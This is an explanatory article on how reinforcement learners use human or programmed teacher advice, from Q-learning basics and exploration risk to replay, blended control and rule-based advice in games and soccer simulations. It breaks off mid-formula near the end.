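# Teacher advice and interactive human guidance in reinforcement learning

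## What is teacher advice in reinforcement learning, and why would a learner need it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner, learns a task by trial and error. The learner acts, receives a number that scores what happened, and changes its behaviour to increase its total score in the long run. It does not need to be shown the right move. Teacher advice, in the broad sense, is help that the learner receives while it is still learning. A person watching a robot may name its next move, type in a rule, press a button to approve or disapprove, or take the joystick for a few seconds. The teacher can also be another program. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) accepts a simple controller as a teacher and does not require the teacher to be an expert in the task.

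Researchers have built reinforcement learning systems that take advice from a teacher since the early 1990s. In 1992, Clouse and Utgoff let a person tell a learner which actions to take. Starting in 2006, Thomaz and Breazeal studied how people teach when they can both give rewards and guide the learner's next action.

### How a reinforcement learner learns

At each time step, the learner is in some state s, such as a square on a map or a set of joint angles in a robot arm, and picks an action a. The environment returns a reward r, a single number, and puts the learner in a new state s′. The learner chooses actions according to its policy π, where π(s,a) is the probability of taking action a in state s. Formally, this setup is a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, the reward function and a discount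 factor γ.

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future rewards count. The learner tries to maximize the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so if γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one, and if γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts.

The action value Q(s,a) is the learner's estimate of that sum if it takes action a in state s and chooses well from then on. With correct estimates, acting well would only mean looking up the largest one. At the start they are not correct, because the learner has neither the reward function nor the transition probabilities and must work from whatever it runs into. Q-learning, a standard algorithm for this, corrects one estimate after every step. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, a survey of the field, give the rule as

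Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ in the new state. The square brackets hold the gap between two guesses about the same quantity. The newer guess is the reward that has just arrived plus the discounted value of the best action available next, and the older guess is the stored Q(s,a). The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap the update closes.

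A learner that always took the action with the highest estimate (the greedy action) would never find out whether a neglected action was better. So it has to explore, which means trying other actions to learn what they do. The usual method is ε-greedy exploration, in which the learner takes a random action with a small probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. Softmax exploration is a smoother alternative that chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its estimate Q(s,a), so that actions with low estimates become rare without a fixed rate of random actions.

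Some learners don't rely on action values. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly to favor actions that were followed by high returns. Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) alongside a value function (the critic). When a step turns out better than the critic's estimate, the update makes the action just taken more likely.

### Learning about a cliff by falling off it

Take a walker on a grid whose route passes ten squares along the edge of a cliff. It has four moves in each square: forward, back, inland and over the edge. Suppose that it has already learned the crossing, so that its greedy move is safe in every square, and that it still explores with ε = 0.1. On each step it makes a random move with probability 0.1, and one random move in four goes over. The chance of falling is 0.1 × ¼ = 0.025 a step. The chance of getting through ten such steps is 0.975 to the tenth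 power, or about 0.78, so the walker falls on about 22% of its crossings. (This counts one decision for each square and ignores detours after a random step back or inland.)

This happens even though the walker's action values are fine, because random moves are chosen without using them. Lowering ε to 0.01 reduces the figure to about 2.5% per crossing, but it also cuts exploration tenfold, so a learner that hasn't yet found a better route will take much longer to find it.

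A walker that starts with no knowledge is worse off. Suppose each ordinary step earns a reward of −1, a fall earns −100, all action values start at zero, and the learning rate α is 0.5. After one step forward from an edge square, the value of "forward" there drops to −0.5. The value of "over" is still zero because the walker has never tried it, so it is now among the highest values for that square. Sooner or later the greedy choice leads off the cliff. The fall ends the attempt and lowers the estimate to −50, halfway to −100; a second fall lowers it to −75. If the walker stores its values in a plain table, a fall from the third square changes no entry for the fourth. Learners that generalise across similar states can need fewer than one fall per square, but they still need the first one.

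García and Fernández argue that in a high-risk environment, a learner cannot completely avoid undesirable situations without some outside knowledge, because random exploration has to visit a bad state before anything can label it as bad. Their standard example is a helicopter learning to hover. Some policies crash it, and ε-greedy exploration may crash it repeatedly. Some bad states are also traps, from which no later actions can recover the best outcome. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) addresses trial and error in dangerous tasks, where the wrong action in some states can break the learning system itself.

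This argument follows from how the algorithms work, but "outside knowledge" can be read broadly enough to include help given without a teacher present. A designer supplies such knowledge by writing −100 into the ten "over" entries before the first crossing, or by letting the walker fall in a simulator, where a fall uses only computing time. The case for a teacher who is present during learning therefore also depends on what the trained walker shows, which is that good starting values do not prevent random moves. The survey makes the same objection to methods that only give the learner a head start, because exploration still leads to new states that the initial knowledge may not cover.

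One could change the algorithm instead. SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, updates its values using the next action the learner actually takes rather than the best next action. Occasional random falls then lower the values of the squares along the edge, and the walker comes to prefer a longer path inland, but only after it has fallen. According to García and Fernández, methods that measure the risk of each action and steer exploration away from risky ones also offer little protection in the early steps, because they learn the risk values along the way.

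Besides being potentially dangerous, random exploration keeps the learner much of the time in parts of the state space that no good policy would visit. In a large problem, this alone can make learning impractically slow. Najar and Chetouani add that the reward function is hard to write, because its designer must anticipate every aspect of the task that matters. A person may find it easier to object when they see the robot doing something silly than to rule it out in advance.

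### Kinds of teacher input

Two questions separate most kinds of teacher input: when it arrives relative to the action, and how much it specifies.

| Teacher input | When it comes | What it carries | At the cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Usually before learning starts | A condition, and what to do or avoid when it holds | "On an edge square, never step towards the drop" |
| Action advice | Before the action | The one action to take in this state | "Forward" |
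| Guidance | Before the action | A smaller set of actions to choose from | "Forward or inland" |
| Evaluative feedback | After the action | Approval or disapproval | A press of the "bad" button |
| Corrective feedback | After the action | The action that would have been right | "Inland, not forward" |
| Takeover | Over a stretch of steps | Direct control by the teacher | The teacher steers the walker inland, then lets go |

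The first five rows follow Najar and Chetouani's taxonomy, though some labels differ. For example, the taxonomy calls action advice a "contextual instruction". It leaves out demonstrations, in which the teacher carries out the task, and a takeover is closer to a demonstration than to anything a teacher says while watching. It also counts rankings of whole recorded runs, from which a program can infer a reward function, as evaluative feedback.

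Timing matters most when a mistake does serious harm. If the walker steps over the edge, the teacher's disapproval comes after the fall. That feedback can still prevent later falls or discourage the walker from going near the edge, but only input given before the action can prevent the fall itself. Feedback also carries less information, since a walker told "good" can stop looking but one told "bad" still has to try the other three moves. Najar and Chetouani arrange the kinds of input on a scale from exploration to control, starting with learning alone and moving through feedback, guidance and instructions to demonstration. Closer to the control end, the learner searches less and the person generally does more work.

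General rules don't quite fit that scale. Somebody writes them once and need not watch every step afterwards, but the writer has to foresee the situations in which a rule should apply and know enough about the robot's sensors and motors to express it in terms the program can use. Action advice is much easier to give, because the teacher leaves the condition unstated and the learner takes it from the current state. But this makes the advice ambiguous. If the teacher says "forward" on the third square, it is unclear whether that also applies to the fourth square or to squares inland. Teacher and learner may also observe different states, since a robot's camera misses some changes that a person sees and detects others that a person misses.

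Terms in this field are used inconsistently, "advice" most of all. Some authors use it narrowly, for suggesting an action when a certain condition is true. Others also count approval and disapproval, and a few count demonstrations. Najar and Chetouani limit it to signals that a teacher can communicate without performing the task. García and Fernández define it much more broadly, as input from any external entity that the learner could use to make decisions and change the course of its exploration. This includes a single action, a set of permitted actions, a complete sequence for the learner to replay, and a reward from a person. A finding that "advice" speeds up learning may therefore refer to a named action in one paper and a button press in another, and there is no reason to expect the two to have the same effect.

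### Where the input enters the algorithm

Najar and Chetouani sort the methods for using a teacher's input into four groups, according to where the input enters the learning program. The program can add the teacher's number to the task's own reward and learn from the total as if all of it had come from the environment. It can use a rule or an approval to raise or lower its value estimates, Q(s,a), directly. It can shift the probabilities of the actions in its policy. Or it can use the input to choose an action, or narrow the options, at a single step without changing anything it has stored.

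Pressing a "good" button has different effects depending on whether the learner treats it as a reward or as a change to its value estimate. If it is a reward, the Q-learning update passes a discounted share of it back to the squares that led there, so the walker learns to seek out places where it tends to receive approval, even if they aren't on the way to the goal. If it is a change to the value estimate, it can stay with the action that earned it. Some researchers prefer this because they assume a person's approval of an action already takes its future consequences into account, and they set the discount factor γ to zero when learning from it.

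Input that affects only the choice of action is the simplest to add and the easiest to withdraw, but the learner still learns only from what it experiences while following the teacher. If a teacher blocks every step over the edge, the untrained walker never falls, so its entry for "over" stays at zero. When the teacher leaves, that untested step still has a higher value than the moves the walker has been penalized for. A designer who wants to keep the learner safe and also teach it what is dangerous must therefore store the teacher's refusals somewhere.

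### From the advice taker to the five steps

The idea of improving a program by telling it things predates Q-learning by about thirty years. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960), written for a conference at Teddington, England, in December 1958 (later authors usually date it 1959), proposed a program called the advice taker. Its behaviour was to be "improvable merely by making statements to it", and the person making them would need little knowledge of how it worked. In the paper's example, the program is given the facts that the speaker is at a desk at home, that the car is also at home, and that the speaker wants to be at the airport. From these facts and some rules about walking and driving, it should deduce that the speaker must walk to the car and then drive to the airport.

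The paper proposed a program that did not exist yet. In the discussion, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said the paper belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas" and criticized one of its premises, that if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. If "at" means "in the immediate neighbourhood of", a long enough chain of these inferences puts everything next to everything else.

McCarthy wanted to instruct the machine mainly in declarative sentences, which describe a situation, and to use imperatives sparingly. A program can work out the logical consequences of a description, and the description's effect depends less on the program's current state. Much of the human input in reinforcement learning is not the kind he preferred. For example, "forward" is an imperative, and pressing the "bad" button only signals disapproval.

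Hayes-Roth, Klahr and Mostow gave the idea a procedure in 1981. RAND's *Advice-Taking and Knowledge Refinement* covers both halves of the work, turning advice into behaviour and then finding and repairing the faults when the behaviour goes wrong. The first working system of this kind played cards, using concepts, rules and heuristics that people had written out as expressions in the programming language LISP. In the summary by Najar and Chetouani, taking advice has five steps:

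1. Request or receive the advice.
2. Convert it into an internal representation.
3. Convert that into a form the program can use, a step known as operationalization.
4. Integrate the result into what the program already has.
5. Judge what the advice was worth.

The third step is the least obvious. *A Problem-Solver for Making Advice Operational* illustrates it with the card game Hearts, where one tip is not to lead a suit in which some opponent has no cards left. A program can represent this tip and still be unable to act on it, because players cannot see each other's hands. Something has to turn the tip into a procedure that uses only visible information, perhaps by estimating from the cards already played whether an opponent has run out of the suit. In the fourth step, new advice may contradict or duplicate old knowledge, according to the lecture notes *Automated Advice Taking*.

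Reinforcement learning systems usually combine the last three steps, and the designer often settles the second in advance by fixing what each button or word means. With action advice, the early steps are almost trivial because "forward" is already one of the walker's four moves and needs little translation. It is harder to decide what to change in the learner after it has made the move, and how far to trust the person who suggested it.

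## How does a learner use an action that the teacher names?

The simplest way to use action advice is to carry it out and treat the result like any other experience. Suppose a learner stands at a fork, with an action value of 0.2 for going left and 0.5 for going right. On its own it goes right, and if it explores with ε = 0.1, it goes left on about one visit in twenty. Now the teacher says "left". The learner goes left, receives a reward of 0, and arrives in a state where the best available action has a value of 0.9. With a learning rate α of 0.5 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the Q-learning update gives

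Q(s, left) ← 0.2 + 0.5 × [0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.2] = 0.505

Left has overtaken right, so next time the learner's greedy choice is left, without any advice.

This calculation has no term for the teacher, so the result would be the same if the learner had gone left at random. The teacher chose which value to update, but the change depended on what happened after the move, which gives the learner some protection against bad advice. If going left had led to a state worth only 0.5, the value of left would have risen to 0.325, and repeating the advice could never raise it above 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The learner would go back to turning right once the teacher stopped giving advice.

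Good advice can fail the same test. If the learner has never explored beyond the left turn, the values there may all still be 0, and the same correct instruction lowers the value of left from 0.2 to 0.1. A designer who wants the advice to count before the learner has learned those values has to add it to the update in another way. The early methods differ mainly in whether and how they do this.

### Clouse and Utgoff's teacher

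*A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning* (Clouse and Utgoff, 1992) added a teacher to an actor-critic learner that Barto, Sutton and Anderson published in 1983. That learner balanced a pole on a moving cart. Its only outside feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell past a critical angle or the cart hit the end of its track.

The learner's actor, the Associative Search Element (ASE), chooses the pushes. Its critic, the Adaptive Critic Element (ACE), learns from the failures to estimate how promising each state is, a number written V(s). After every push the critic computes the temporal-difference error

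δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

A positive δ makes the actor more likely to repeat the push in that state, and a negative δ makes it less likely. The actor can therefore learn at every step without waiting for the pole to fall.

A push can take several steps to show its effect, so both elements keep eligibility traces. A trace is a number that rises when the learner visits a state or takes an action there, and then fades. Each new δ changes every stored value in proportion to its trace. If the traces halve at each step, the latest push gets the full correction, the push before it gets half, and the one before that gets a quarter.

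Sheppard and Salzberg, in *Bootstrapping Memory-Based Learning with Genetic Algorithms*, describe how Clouse and Utgoff monitored a learner's overall progress. When performance failed to improve, Clouse and Utgoff reset the traces of both elements, and an external teacher then supplied explicit actions to change the direction of learning.

Resetting the traces to zero makes credit start with the teacher's first action, so the learner's earlier mistakes receive none. Suppose the learner makes three wrong pushes in a row, then the teacher names the right one, which produces a positive δ. Without the reset, the three wrong pushes would receive a half, a quarter and an eighth of the credit, and the actor would become more likely to repeat them.

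Accounts of the method differ on when the teacher steps in. In Sheppard and Salzberg's version, the teacher steps in when the learner is not making progress. Najar and Chetouani class the advice as an instruction given interactively during the task, which would let a person step in whenever they see a need. The two may describe the same arrangement, since that person could be the one who notices that learning has stalled. But a program that only tracks progress would not call the teacher when a learner that is improving is about to make a very bad move.

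The sources also disagree about what happens after the learner carries out the named action. According to Najar and Chetouani, the method positively reinforces the actions that the teacher proposes, so the learner is rewarded simply for following advice. Rosenstein and Barto (2002), in *Supervised Learning Combined with an Actor-Critic Architecture*, describe the teacher's influence as indirect, reaching the actor only through the action's effect on the environment and the resulting δ.

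Whether the learner gets a bonus for following advice changes what happens when the advice is bad. Suppose the teacher at the fork wrongly says "left" when left leads to a dead end worth 0. If the learner goes by the consequences alone, the value of left drops from 0.2 to 0.1. If it also receives a bonus of 1 for doing as the teacher said, the value rises to 0.6 and overtakes right. The bonus keeps the learner following good advice before it has learned any values, but it does the same for bad advice.

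### What an expert's choice says about the alternatives

A year earlier, in *Two Kinds of Training Information for Evaluation Function Learning*, the same two researchers distinguished between the future payoff that follows from a state and the choice that an expert makes there (Utgoff and Clouse, 1991). Temporal-difference updates use the payoff. The expert's choice needs a different kind of update because it provides no number, only a ranking of the chosen option above all the others.

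Their programs score each state with a weighted sum of its features, H(s) = W·F(s), where F(s) lists the features and W their weights. If an expert moves to state C when states B and D were also available, then C should score higher than both:

W·(F(C) − F(B)) > 0 and W·(F(C) − F(D)) > 0

When one of these inequalities fails, the program adjusts the weights to correct it, without waiting for the outcome of the move. At the fork, "left" would mean immediately raising the score of left above that of right, regardless of what lay beyond. The order of the states is also easier to learn than exact payoffs, because infinitely many scoring functions produce the right order, and the program needs only the order to choose a move.

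Utgoff and Clouse tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. One program learned from reward, another from the choices of an expert (a brute-force search for the best move), and a third from both. They trained each program until it solved the puzzle optimally or its weights began to cycle.

| Disks | Payoff only | Expert's choices only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
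| 3 | 1,308 weight adjustments | 5 adjustments, 7 questions to the expert | 35 adjustments, 6 questions |
| 4 | 10,301 adjustments | 9 adjustments, 30 questions | 131 adjustments, 14 questions |
| 5 | Never solved it optimally | 11 adjustments, 31 questions | 409 adjustments, 24 questions |

On this toy puzzle, one adjustment based on an expert's choice had as much effect as hundreds based on reward. The combined program queried the expert only when the size of its last temporal-difference error exceeded 0.9, so it asked less often as its scores improved. It needed only one training run on each version of the puzzle. Clouse later studied rules for when to ask the expert.

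The brute-force expert never made a mistake, so these results don't show what happens when the expert's ranking is wrong. Utgoff and Clouse expected a learner to pick up the basics quickly from an imperfect expert and then correct the expert's flaws from payoff. But they saw that their rule for asking could prevent this correction. When the expert stops giving advice, the learner's error may rise for a while before it falls. The rise makes the learner ask again, and the answers restore the choices it was about to improve on.

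### Replaying the teacher's actions

In the fork example, the learner uses the teacher's advice once and then discards the experience. In *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, Lin (1992) stored such experiences for reuse. Each record holds the state, the action, the next state and the reward. The learner repeatedly feeds old records to its learning algorithm as if they were happening again, which Lin called experience replay. A taught lesson is a series of these records, from a starting position to the end of the task, in which the teacher chose the actions. This is strictly a demonstration, but each step still pairs one state with one action that the learner did not choose.

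Lin replayed lessons backwards. Suppose a lesson has three steps and ends with a reward of 1, and all values start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 as before. One backward pass gives the last step a value of 0.5, the middle step 0.225 and the first step about 0.10. If the lesson is replayed forwards, the first pass changes only the last step's value, and the first step's value doesn't change until the third pass.

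How much a learner can gain from actions it did not choose depends on which values it stores. Who picked the action does not matter for an action value Q(s,a), but it does for V(s), which describes how well the learner does from state s under its current policy. If the learner replays a bad move that it would no longer make, V(s) falls even though its present behaviour has not become worse. Lin's actor-critic learners were therefore quite sensitive to replaying actions that their current policies rarely chose, and the Q-learners were much less so. Even the Q-learners did badly when replay was unrestricted, because they stored their values in neural networks, where a change for one state also affects others. Lin therefore had the learners skip their own past actions that had become unlikely. The taught lessons were close to optimal, so the learners could replay every action in them.

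In either case, the learner updates only the action that someone took, because Lin argues that a single experience carries no information about the other actions. Utgoff and Clouse would draw a conclusion about all of them from the same choice, but they have to assume that the expert chose well. Lin does not need this assumption, because the learner becomes less likely to take a taught action if it leads to a state that the learner estimates to be poor. A lesson can therefore include mistakes and still be useful, though Lin expected learners to benefit more from experts than from naive teachers.

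The main test was a survival game on a 25-by-25 grid with fifteen pieces of food and four enemies. The learner could see only its surroundings. Lin played two games in the learner's place, collected all the food in both, and recorded them as lessons. In the easier version of the task, where anything learned about moving north carried over to the other three directions, the lessons added almost nothing to the gains from replay. In the harder version, where it did not carry over, the taught learners improved noticeably faster but ended at about the same level as the untaught ones.

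Lin also describes a robot that learned to dock with a battery charger only when it was taught. To get a tight connection, the robot had to drive into the charger. But early in its training it learned to avoid obstacles, so it never ran into the charger and never discovered the reward for doing so. One lesson, from one starting position, was enough to make the task learnable, and with four lessons the robot learned it rapidly. A named action seems to be most useful when the learner's own habits keep it away from the experience it needs.

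### Blending two actions into one

Rosenstein and Barto let the learner and the teacher control the same action together. With a slight change of notation, the action that the environment receives is

a = k·aE + (1 − k)·aT

Here aT is the teacher's action and aE is the learner's, including some random noise for exploration. The number k, from 0 to 1, sets how much control the learner has. Suppose both are steering a ship. The learner's policy suggests a heading of 30°, noise changes it to 34°, and the teacher chooses 90°. At k = 0.25, the ship steers 0.25 × 34 + 0.75 × 90 = 76°. Discrete actions such as "left" and "right" can't be averaged, so for them k is the probability of executing the learner's action.

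The value of k can differ from state to state. In Rosenstein and Barto's automatic version, k starts at 0 and rises a little on each attempt in the states the learner passes through, so control shifts to the learner where it has practised. In states the learner rarely visits, k slowly falls again. The learner can also lower k when it needs help, or a person can set k to 0 and take over.

The same k also governs what the learner learns. Writing aA for the policy's action without the noise, the update moves aA by

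α [ kδ(aE − aA) + (1 − k)(aT − aA) ]

(In a neural network, one multiplies this by a gradient that spreads the change over the weights.) The first term is the usual actor-critic update, which moves the policy towards the noisy action if δ is positive and away from it if δ is negative. The second term moves the policy towards the teacher's action regardless of the outcome.

With the headings above, let δ be −0.5 and α be 0.1. The first term is 0.25 × (−0.5) × 4 = −0.5 and the second is 0.75 × 60 = 45, so after multiplying their sum by α, the policy's heading moves about 4.5° towards the teacher's. By Rosenstein and Barto's reading, the 1992 method in effect multiplies the second term by δ as well. That term then becomes −22.5, and the heading moves about 2.3° away from the teacher's, possibly only because the critic is still untrained. When δ is close to 0, such a learner learns almost nothing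 from the teacher. Rosenstein and Barto concede that this may be suitable if one trusts the critic more than the teacher, in which case the teacher is just another source of exploration.

Input from the teacher can also quickly undo what the learner has gained by reinforcement. In this example, even at k = 0.9, the teacher's term is 6, while the trial-and-error term is only −1.8. Rosenstein and Barto list this among their unsolved problems. They were looking for ways to weaken the copying without weakening the person's control over the robot.

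In a test of the method, a human operator used a mouse to steer a simulated robot arm that had to insert a peg into one of several slots. At first the arm depended completely on the operator, but after five to ten attempts the learner had enough data to propose movements, which appeared on the screen as short bars. In one published example, the learner picks up the peg again and heads for the middle slot. The operator wants the upper one and briefly corrects the movement, and the learner then completes the task.

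The learner could not have avoided that error, because nothing it observed indicated which slot was the target. A correction like this gets the peg into the right slot but cannot teach the learner to choose the slot next time, since the state looks the same whichever slot the operator has in mind. Lin likewise warns that, for robots generally, the best action given what a person sees may not be the best one given what the robot senses. For the peg task, Rosenstein and Barto considered full autonomy undesirable. They wanted to give a tired operator short breaks, and they do not report comparing the learner's skill with the operator's.

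### Doing better than the teacher

The clearest cases of a learner overtaking its teacher come from Rosenstein and Barto's other experiments, in which the teacher was a simple feedback controller. In one, a simulated ship had to reach a goal as fast as possible through a water current. The controller always pointed the ship straight at the goal, which works every time but takes 1,111 seconds, while the best possible route takes 536.6. The learner got a reward of −1 for every second. With the controller's help, it reached the goal on its first attempt, which Rosenstein and Barto describe as virtually impossible by reinforcement learning alone. Its times improved rapidly over the first hundred attempts, then approached the optimum more slowly.

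In another version, the controller steered for the first 1,000 attempts while the learner only watched and learned, and then the learner took over entirely. Its results looked much better from then on, but the ship's travel times had not improved during those 1,000 attempts, and the gradual handover earned more total reward over the whole of training.

In *Reinforcement Learning With Supervision by a Stable Controller*, Rosenstein and Barto trained a learner to move an arm with as little effort as possible, measured as total torque over the movement. The controller moved the joints in a straight line to their target angles. In simulation, this took 258 newton-metre-seconds of effort, while two example movements after 5,000 attempts took 228 and 229. On a real arm with seven joints, the learner did worse than the controller for the first 10 to 20 attempts. Its untrained policy output no movement,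 and blending that with the controller's commands slowed the arm while it was working against gravity. After 120 attempts, the arm used about 20% less effort than under the controller alone.

The learner's average movement also took slightly longer, 4.34 seconds instead of 4.16. The straight line was a good solution for speed, but the learner got ahead because the reward measured effort. These experiments therefore show a learner improving on a teacher that was crude or good at something else, but they provide little evidence about expert human teachers. In Lin's survival game, the best taught learner collected all the food in 39.9% of 8,000 test games, while Lin, restricted to the same local view, did so most of the time. Lin attributed the difference to planning ahead and remembering where food had been, which the learners did not do.

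A learner must depart from its teacher's advice at some point if reinforcement is to make it better than the teacher. If right at the fork is actually worth 0.95 but the teacher always says "left", an obedient learner raises its estimate for left towards 0.81 and leaves its estimate for right at 0.5, because it never tries right. Tabular Q-learning is guaranteed to eventually find the best policy only if the learner keeps trying every action in every state, which an obedient learner can't do when the teacher advises it at every step. In the ship and arm experiments, the noise in aE and the gradual rise of k made the learner depart from the advice, but this also brought back some of the risk that the teacher was there to prevent.

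A learner can sometimes outperform its teacher without trying anything new, if it copies only the teacher's successes. Sheppard and Salzberg had a simulated aircraft learn to evade two missiles by storing past situations and repeating the action taken in the most similar one. This is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense, and on its own it struggled to get above 45% successful evasions. They then used a genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects successful strategies, as the teacher, and stored only the runs in which the teacher's aircraft escaped. When the teacher was escaping in only 2–10% of its runs, the student was escaping in 50–80%. When they waited for the teacher to reach 90% before storing anything, the student reached 98–100%, against about 95% for the teacher, without discovering any new manoeuvres.

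## How can a teacher give general rules or spoken advice?

A teacher who guides the cliff walker by naming single actions has to say "forward" on each of the ten edge squares, and perhaps again on the next crossing if the learner's values do not yet favour it. The rule "on an edge square, never step towards the drop" covers all ten squares, including those the walker has not reached yet. A rule can replace far more individual pieces of advice when the state includes continuous measurements. A soccer program that measures its distance to every other player will almost never meet exactly the same state twice, so advice tied to one exact state would apply only once. The rule "hold the ball if no opponent is within 8 metres" covers an unlimited number of states.

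The teacher has to state a rule's condition in terms the learner can check. The designer has to decide how a sentence of advice should change the learner's action values, and how the learner can override the advice when experience shows it is wrong.

### Building a rule into the network

*Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) describes RATLE, a system in which a person watches the learner and occasionally interrupts with an instruction in a simple programming language. The learner is a neural network that does Q-learning. Its inputs describe the state, and each output gives the value Q(s,a) of one action. A compiler turns the instruction into extra units in this network.

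Nandivada (2000), in *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, a set of lecture slides on an earlier version of the system, shows a rule from a video game:

IF an enemy IS (near AND west) AND an obstacle IS (near AND north)
THEN MULTIACTION MoveEast, MoveNorth END

The learner should step east, away from the enemy, and then go north past the obstacle. The compiler translates this in four steps:

1. It adds a unit, A, that switches on when both conditions hold.
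2. It connects A to the MoveEast output, so that the value of moving east rises whenever A is on.
3. It lets A switch on a memory unit, which the network can read at the next time step.
4. It adds another unit, B, that switches on if the memory unit was on one step ago and the learner's last move was east. B raises the value of MoveNorth.

The check on the last move matters because the second half of the plan makes sense only if the learner carried out the first half. Memory units also allow loops. In another of Nandivada's examples, a learner that is surrounded and has an enemy nearby keeps pushing and moving east until it is no longer surrounded or can no longer push.

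An ordinary network unit can act as a logical "and" if its weights are right. Suppose each of the two conditions adds 4 to A's input when it holds, and A has a fixed offset of −6. The total is +2 when both hold and −2 when only one does. The usual S-shaped function turns these totals into outputs of about 0.88 and 0.12, so A is nearly on when both conditions hold and nearly off when only one does.

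Suppose the connection from A to MoveEast has a weight of 1, the network previously valued moving east at 0.3, and the best alternative is worth 0.8. With A on, the value of moving east rises to 0.3 + 0.88 = 1.18, and the learner takes the advice at once, even though it has no experience supporting the move. If going east turns out to be worth only 0.5, the Q-learning error is 0.5 − 1.18 = −0.68. Training then lowers the weight of the connection from A, along with the other weights that contributed to the estimate. Once the value of moving east drops below 0.8, the learner ignores the advice. Training can also adjust the weights leading into A, which changes the rule's condition. If the rule works only when the enemy is very close, training can narrow the condition accordingly.

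### What the rules did for the learner

In the test game, the learner could move or push in four directions or do nothing. It divided its surroundings into sectors, and its inputs measured how much of each sector each type of object filled. Learners trained for 1,000 episodes, received one of four sets of advice, and trained for another 2,000. A comparison group trained for all 3,000 episodes without advice. Nandivada gives these averages:

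| Advice | Total reward | Enemies captured | Rewards collected | Actions survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| SimpleMoves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
| NonLocalMoves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| ElimEnemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| Surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

Each set of advice raised the total reward by 30% to 52%. The other columns suggest that the learners took up the content of the advice. Learners given rules about eliminating enemies captured almost three times as many enemies as the comparison group, and those given rules about being surrounded survived longest.

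In another experiment, described in *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, Maclin and Shavlik (1994) varied the timing of advice and found that it improved the expected reward at whatever stage of training the learner received it. In Nandivada's summary, learners advised after 0, 1,000 or 2,000 episodes all converged to the same level. This is useful for a person watching the learner, who often can't identify a bad habit until it has developed. Early advice still lets the learner collect more reward during training.

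Nandivada considers it a weakness that the 1994 system accepted only one piece of advice at a time. In their 1996 work, Maclin and Shavlik found that giving more advice later in training could bring further gains, and that their method was more powerful than a naive technique for using advice. Those gains came from good advice in a small game, and the observer still had to write something close to a program in the advice language.

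### Adding a bonus to the recommended action

A rule can stay outside the network, as in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, where Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004) kept the rules in a separate "advice unit". They used Keepaway, a simulated soccer task in which three keepers try to keep the ball from two takers in a 20-by-20-metre square. The keepers receive a constant reward for each time step they keep possession, so an action's value estimates how much longer the episode will last. The keeper with the ball either holds it or passes to a teammate.

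The 8-metre rule was added because the keepers passed too often early in training. Whenever a keeper has to choose an action, the advice unit checks each rule against the current state of the game. If a rule applies, the unit adds 2.0 to the value of the action it recommends or subtracts 2.0 from the value of the action it advises against. The learner then compares the totals.

Suppose the learned values are 9 for holding and 10 for passing, and the nearest taker is 12 metres away. The bonus raises the value of holding to 11, so the keeper holds. If holding is really worth 9, the learning algorithm gradually lowers the learned part to 7, which brings the total back to 9. The keeper then goes back to passing, having unlearned the rule even though the bonus still applies.

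The advice unit can use information that the learner doesn't have. Kuhlmann and colleagues count this as an advantage because the person writing a rule need not know which features the learner uses. But it also limits how well the learner can unlearn bad advice. One of their rules recommended passing to a teammate in a different quarter of the field if that quarter contained no opponents. The keepers' own features don't show which quarter a player is in, because they stay the same when the whole scene is rotated. If the rule is good near one line and bad near another, the learner can't distinguish the two cases and can only correct the rule on average.

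Kuhlmann and colleagues ran five learning trials with each of four rules and five without advice. With the 8-metre rule, the keepers consistently kept the ball longer, but to the researchers' surprise they did not learn faster. The rule about empty quarters had a similar effect. A rule to pass along open lanes helped less, and a rule against passing along the edge of the field gave no consistent benefit.

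Combining rules usually worked better than no advice but worse than a single rule, possibly because conflicting rules cancel out. For example, if the nearest taker is 12 metres away and the lane to a teammate is open, both holding and passing gain 2.0, so the choice is the same as without advice. The players could also see in all directions, instead of in the simulator's usual 90-degree cone, so the advice unit always evaluated the conditions correctly. A robot that can't see the opponent behind it would sometimes apply the 8-metre rule when it shouldn't.

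The size of the bonus is a further difficulty. Adding 2.0 has no effect on the choice if passing leads by 3, and it may take many games to unlearn if passing leads by only 0.1. (Another technique, potential-based advice, constructs the bonus so as to leave the best policy unchanged.)

### Rules that the learner may break at a price

Instead of adding a fixed amount, the program can treat the rule as a requirement on the values and search for values that satisfy it. Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues (2005), in *Giving Advice about Preferred Actions to Reinforcement Learners Via Knowledge-Based Kernel Regression*, did this with a learner that computes each action's value as a weighted sum of features. The teacher describes a region of states and sets a minimum value for some action there. With d as the distance to the nearest opponent in metres, the 8-metre rule might become

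if d ≥ 8, then Q(hold) ≥ 10 + (d − 8)

so that holding must be worth at least 14 when the opponent is 12 metres away.

The constraint is soft, which means that the learner may violate it at a cost. Torrey, Walker and colleagues (2008), in *Advice Taking and Transfer Learning*, put the idea into one line. After each batch of games, the learner chooses the weights that minimize

ModelSize + C × DataMisfit + μ × AdviceMisfit

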